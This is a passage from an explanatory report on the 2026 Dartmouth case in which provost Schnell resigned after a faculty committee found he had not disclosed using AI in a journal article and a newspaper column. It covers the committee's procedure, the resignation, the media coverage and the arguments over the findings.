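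This policy has the most relevant wording, but it is also the one that least clearly applies to Schnell's work. It covers Geisel's faculty and staff in their roles at the medical school. Schnell's appointment as provost came with faculty positions in both mathematics and medicine, and research on reaction rates could belong to either. He had told Claude that the article was chemical rather than biological, which doesn't strengthen the link to medicine. The column is harder to connect with Geisel because it was about what a college degree should certify.

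Geisel's policy also requires people to cooperate and tell the truth in proceedings under it. The committee's review wasn't such a proceeding, so the general code is a better basis for criticizing Schnell's failure to provide the logs.

### The formal status of the findings

The committee's conclusions were advice to the president, because it was not following the complaint procedures under these policies or recommending discipline. The conclusions carry weight because five well-qualified people examined the evidence, but they did not come from a case in which Schnell had formal rights.

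Geisel's procedure for serious complaints against faculty members shows what those rights can include:

1. The school notifies the faculty member in writing, normally within 30 days of the complaint, and describes the allegations.
2. The faculty member has 30 days to respond in writing and may bring an adviser to meetings.
3. If the dean appoints an investigator, either side can object that the person is biased or has a conflict of interest. The investigation normally takes no more than 60 days.
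4. Both sides can comment on the preliminary findings before the investigator finishes the report.
5. The dean announces any action within 30 days of receiving the final report.

If each of these stages took the full time allowed, the process would last about five months, so a complaint made on 25 September could have continued until late February 2027. The committee delivered its report in 32 days.

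The chance to comment on preliminary findings would have been especially useful here, because Schnell could have produced the author instructions he remembered or conceded that he was wrong about them. In the opening account of its work, the committee mentions requesting logs and a meeting, but doesn't mention giving him a draft to answer. His complaint about this is weaker because he did not agree to a meeting.

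But the ordinary procedure would have been awkward to use against a provost. Under Geisel's policy, the provost handles complaints against the dean and settles some disagreements over who should deal with a case. Suspected research misconduct goes to the provost or the vice provost for research. Schnell could therefore have had a say in how the college handled a complaint against him. Beilock had a good practical reason to create a separate committee, but it could still have given Schnell a chance to comment on its findings.

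#### Standard of proof

Geisel's investigators use a "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which requires that an allegation be more likely true than not. The committee stated no standard of proof in its summary or description of its method.

The standard of proof makes little difference to the basic facts, because Schnell had acknowledged most of them. It would matter much more for a finding that he had deliberately misled someone. Suppose an investigator thought it 60% likely that he left Claude out of his email on purpose. That would support such a finding under the preponderance standard, but not under the stricter "clear and convincing" standard that some institutions use for serious charges. The committee's summary contains no finding about intent.

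#### Research misconduct

The summary also contains no finding of research misconduct, which US federal rules define as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Undisclosed AI editing doesn't obviously fit any of the three. The committee didn't accuse Schnell of inventing or altering data, and plagiarism normally means taking another person's words or ideas. Geisel's professionalism policy leaves allegations of research misconduct to a separate procedure, so a finding that he fell short of that policy doesn't settle whether he committed it.

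#### Possible discipline

If the college had opened a disciplinary case, the consequences could have been serious. A violation of the Code of Ethical Conduct can lead to dismissal, under the procedures that apply to the person's position. Geisel's sanctions for faculty range from a letter of reprimand to removal from an administrative post or loss of a tenured appointment. Schnell resigned the day after the committee reported, which removed the college's most obvious reason to open a case.

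## October and November 2026: the resignation and the dispute over the findings

On Wednesday 28 October, the day after the committee finished its report, Beilock told the campus in a message that Schnell had resigned and was leaving the university, and that the historian Matthew Delmont would be interim provost. She also said the report was available to read, so the public could read the findings only after Schnell's departure was settled. Over the following month, people argued about whether the findings justified his departure.

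### The resignation

In the message, which Dartmouth College posted online, Beilock wrote that Schnell had resigned "out of respect for his colleagues and the institution." She added, "This was his decision," and thanked him for his leadership. Schnell referred reporters to his attorneys, and neither he nor they seem to have responded publicly to the findings since.

If Beilock's statement is accurate, she didn't dismiss Schnell. She could still have pressed him to resign, for example by telling him that he had lost her confidence, but no public evidence shows that she did.

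Schnell had good reasons to resign without being asked. According to Palmer, he was less than two weeks away from a no-confidence vote by faculty leaders, so the vote was due by about 10 November. A no-confidence vote formally states that the voters no longer trust an official, but it usually can't remove anyone, since that power belongs to the president or the trustees. A provost who loses one still has to work with the same faculty on budgets, appointments and academic policy, and this vote would have come soon after the committee's findings.

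His resignation made the vote moot, so nobody found out how many faculty leaders wanted him to leave. Palmer had reported in September that "some" students and faculty were calling for his firing, but they could have been a large majority or a vocal minority.

Schnell's departure from the university is harder to explain than his resignation as provost. Administrators who step down often return to teaching and research, and he had faculty appointments in mathematics and medicine. The committee had not recommended that he lose them or face any other discipline. He may not have wanted to work alongside the people who had investigated him, or his lawyers may have negotiated a complete exit. Beilock's message doesn't establish whether either explanation is true.

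### The interim provost

Delmont, an expert on African American history and the civil rights movement, came to Dartmouth in 2019. He had been an associate dean and had chaired the Department of African and African American Studies. His appointment runs through June 2028, about 20 months, which is longer than Schnell was provost. Beilock evidently didn't plan to replace Schnell quickly.

In Dartmouth's *A Q&A With Interim Provost Matthew Delmont* (2026), published on 6 November, Delmont said his first job was "to provide stability" by keeping the regular work of the office and the deans moving. He also wanted to strengthen internal communications across campus. This was a sensible priority because faculty had complained for almost a year that the administration made decisions about AI without them, though Delmont did not connect it to those complaints.

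The college continued with its AI plans after Schnell resigned on 28 October. The anniversary conference opened the next day, and Delmont talked with students there about their projects. Beilock had written that the college still had to "establish shared AI norms" in the same message that announced the departure of Schnell, whom the committee had faulted over AI. Schnell's defenders made a similar point about unsettled norms in November.

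### Headlines about the detector

Some coverage gave the impression that software had caused Schnell's resignation. *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* (Williams, 2026) put the detector in its headline, although its summary correctly credits a faculty committee. *Dartmouth provost resigns after review finds undisclosed AI use* (Hughes, 2026) gave a better short account because its headline mentions both the review and the missing disclosure.

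The headline about the detector has the order of events right, since Pangram flagged the column in August and Schnell resigned in October. It omits the committee's review in between. The detector results prompted that review, but the committee did not rely on them.

The Associated Press story that ABC News carried made a different mistake, reporting that Schnell's column "was found to be entirely written by AI." A score of 100% doesn't establish that, and the committee never found that AI wrote the entire column.

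These errors affect how people judge the outcome, because someone who thinks a detector ended Schnell's career could reasonably worry that a false positive might end any writer's career, or think that proof of bias in Pangram would clear him. Stanley Druckenmiller's case suggests that a detector score alone does not decide the outcome. His column had the same score as Schnell's, and his publisher found no violation of its rules.

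### The defense that AI was only an editor

Hendershott published the fullest defense of Schnell on 30 November in Crisis Magazine, a Catholic publication. She argued that he had used AI for work that human editors have always done, and she compared it with the editing of her ninth book. Her copy editor fixed grammar and punctuation, pointed out unclear arguments, revised some sentences, and caught incorrect dates, percentages and footnotes, but the ideas remained Hendershott's. She wrote that she might have met a fate like Schnell's if she had asked AI for the same changes.

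The comparison to copyediting covers more of Schnell's AI use than it might seem to. A good copy editor notices when a percentage in the text disagrees with one in a footnote, and Schnell told the journal he had run similar consistency checks. But copy editors don't normally fix an author's computer code or draft a reply to the referees, and the prompts show Schnell using AI for both.

A book's publisher also usually knows about the copy editor, because it hires the editor or at least expects the author to have one. Hendershott and her editor tracked their changes through several rounds, so there is a record of what each of them did. The editors of ChemSystemsChem had no such record for Claude, which Schnell hadn't told them about.

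Hendershott also accused Schnell's critics, including Beilock, of caring more about the presence of AI than its function. This is unfair to Beilock, who had asked the committee to examine how he used AI as well as whether he had followed the rules. In her message announcing the resignation, she asked leaders to model "transparency and human judgment" and didn't object to the use of AI itself.

The accusation fits The Washington Post much better, because the newspaper's rule did not distinguish light editing from having ChatGPT write everything. But Schnell chose to send his column there.

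She wrote that nothing in the public record suggests AI supplied Schnell's "scientific expertise, research findings, or intellectual judgment." The committee did not find that AI had supplied any of the three, so its findings do not contradict this part of her defense. People who say a machine did his research are going beyond the evidence.

Her claim is strongest about his expertise, which he had built up over decades before ChatGPT existed. The weakest part concerns his judgment, because he asked Claude whether the paper had scientific problems that should stop him from submitting it, though he could ask for a second opinion and still make the decision himself. Her claim can't be fully confirmed from the public record without his personal ChatGPT logs.

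### Whether Dartmouth made him a scapegoat

Hendershott called Schnell a scapegoat because Dartmouth had spent years promoting AI and then, in her view, sacrificed him for embracing it more enthusiastically than the college was ready to.

The college promoted AI. In September 2026, when the controversy reached campus, Beilock published an essay in The Atlantic titled "Why I Want More AI at Dartmouth." Warner, who called her position "very sensible," thought it might leave Schnell "on solid ground." He said he couldn't predict what would happen, and his guess was wrong.

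The findings were mostly about whether the provost told people he used AI. The guess would have been reasonable if the dispute had been about whether a provost should use it. A college can encourage its faculty to use Claude and still expect them to follow a journal's disclosure rule, just as it can encourage students to use the library and still expect citations.

Schnell also did some of the promoting himself. According to a college spokesperson quoted by The Dartmouth (2026), he first announced the partnership with Anthropic to the faculty, so he was an unlikely person to take the blame for somebody else's AI policy.

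The word "scapegoat" fits better if Schnell's fault was common and only he faced consequences for it. Palmer reports that 71% of chief academic officers in the 2026 Inside Higher Ed survey used AI in their work for some purpose. The figure doesn't show how many used it in publications or failed to disclose it. Beilock asked the committee to examine only Schnell, so its report can't show whether he was less careful than other senior people at Dartmouth. If ten colleagues had left the same statement out of their papers, he would still have broken the rule, but the college would find it harder to explain why it reviewed only him.

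One answer to that complaint is that the chief academic officer has more responsibility for academic standards than an ordinary professor, so it makes sense to look at his work first. Another is that Schnell made his position worse during the review by withholding his personal logs and not mentioning Claude in his email to the journal. Other people's behavior doesn't explain those choices, although he may have had legal or private reasons for withholding the logs.

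### The defense that the rules were unclear

Another argument for Schnell was that Dartmouth had no clear rules for him to break. The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (17 November 2026) reported that scholars thought so. One asked, "Who can hang a man in the wild, wild west," and said that "wild, wild west" accurately described AI in higher education.

This is a fair criticism of the committee's findings on Dartmouth policy, which rest on general standards rather than rules about AI. A professor who read the college's policies and guidance in the summer of 2026 could have been unsure what the college would do about an undisclosed AI edit.

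The argument is much weaker against the findings on his publishers. The Post's rule may be too strict, but it is clear about ChatGPT. The journal's policy left more room for argument, but an author who is unsure whether to disclose AI use can ask the editor or add a sentence disclosing it in a few minutes.

Schnell also had more power than almost anyone at Dartmouth to make its rules clearer. When he took office in July 2025, a steering committee to develop campus-wide AI policies had already been recommended to him. He had only 16 months in the job, and agreeing on new faculty rules can take longer than that. Even so, the lack of clear rules was a much weaker excuse for him than it would have been for a junior professor.

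### The double standard between administrators and students

Schnell's critics thought he had got away with something students could not. Warner made this argument in a column titled "AI for Me, but Not for Thee" on 24 September, the day before Beilock convened the committee. He cited Eli Moyse, a senior studying government and creative writing, who had written in the student newspaper that Schnell should be fired. Moyse called Schnell's actions an "insult" and thought it hypocritical to use AI to write a column about students who cheat with AI.

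Warner argued that a student who didn't disclose AI-generated text would be in significant trouble. He was right about the rules for coursework, which were stricter than the college's advice to faculty.

| | Undergraduate coursework | Schnell's journal article | Schnell's Post column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the writer may use AI | The instructor | The publisher | The newspaper |
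| Starting position | Banned unless the instructor permits it | Allowed | Banned |
| What a writer who uses AI must do | Get permission and acknowledge it | Disclose it | Withdraw the piece or rewrite it without AI |
| Dartmouth's own position on disclosure | Required | Advised | Advised |

The last issue is the double standard between student essays and journal articles, and there is a reason for some of it. An instructor assigns an essay to find out what the student can do, and undisclosed AI help defeats that purpose. Journals publish articles because the results are useful, which may be just as true if Claude helped with the wording. It makes sense for the college to leave the rules on publications to publishers, who know what they need from an author.

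But this reason doesn't help Schnell much, because a publisher's rules apply to an author as an instructor's rules apply to a student. The Post banned AI, and the journal allowed it if authors acknowledged using it. The committee found that Schnell broke both rules.

The critics are therefore right that Dartmouth's written rules required less of the provost than of a first-year student. Their complaint is harder to sustain about the outcome. By the end of October, Schnell had lost his position as provost and his place at the university, and the college had published excerpts from his private prompts under his name. Few students would expect worse for two undisclosed uses of AI. Warner and Moyse wrote before any of this happened, when it was reasonable to doubt that the college would act.

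Schnell was inconsistent because he argued that AI use should be visible and then did not disclose his own. Moyse's charge of hypocrisy needs a small correction, since Schnell's column did not simply condemn students for using AI.

### Responsibility and credit

Schnell had told the student newspaper that he was "fully responsible" for anything he signed. In a post on 14 October, The Floating Continent argued that accepting responsibility for a text is different from writing it, and that readers are owed the truth about both.

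The post gives the example of computer programming. A programmer writes code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Nobody claims to be the author of those instructions, but a good programmer takes full responsibility for whether the software works. The distinction is also practical, because people can find the cause of a failure faster if they know which part a person wrote and which part a machine generated.

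That applies directly to Schnell's journal article, because Claude had worked on its code and figures. Suppose another chemist finds that a curve in one figure doesn't match the data. If the article says that an AI model generated the figures, the chemist will check the plotting code early. Without that statement, the chemist may spend a week looking for a mistake in the mathematics, even if Schnell is willing to take the blame.

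The post also discusses Indradhanush Gupta, a software engineer who stopped listing Claude as a coauthor of his code because he thought the credit let people shirk responsibility for mistakes. His worry is reasonable, but an author can name the AI and accept responsibility in the same sentence, as many journals ask authors to do.

The comparison works less well for the column. A compiler follows fixed rules and preserves the programmer's meaning, while a language model asked to refine an argument may change what it claims. Readers of an opinion column also have no code to debug, but they may want to know whether the provost of Dartmouth chose the words they are reading.
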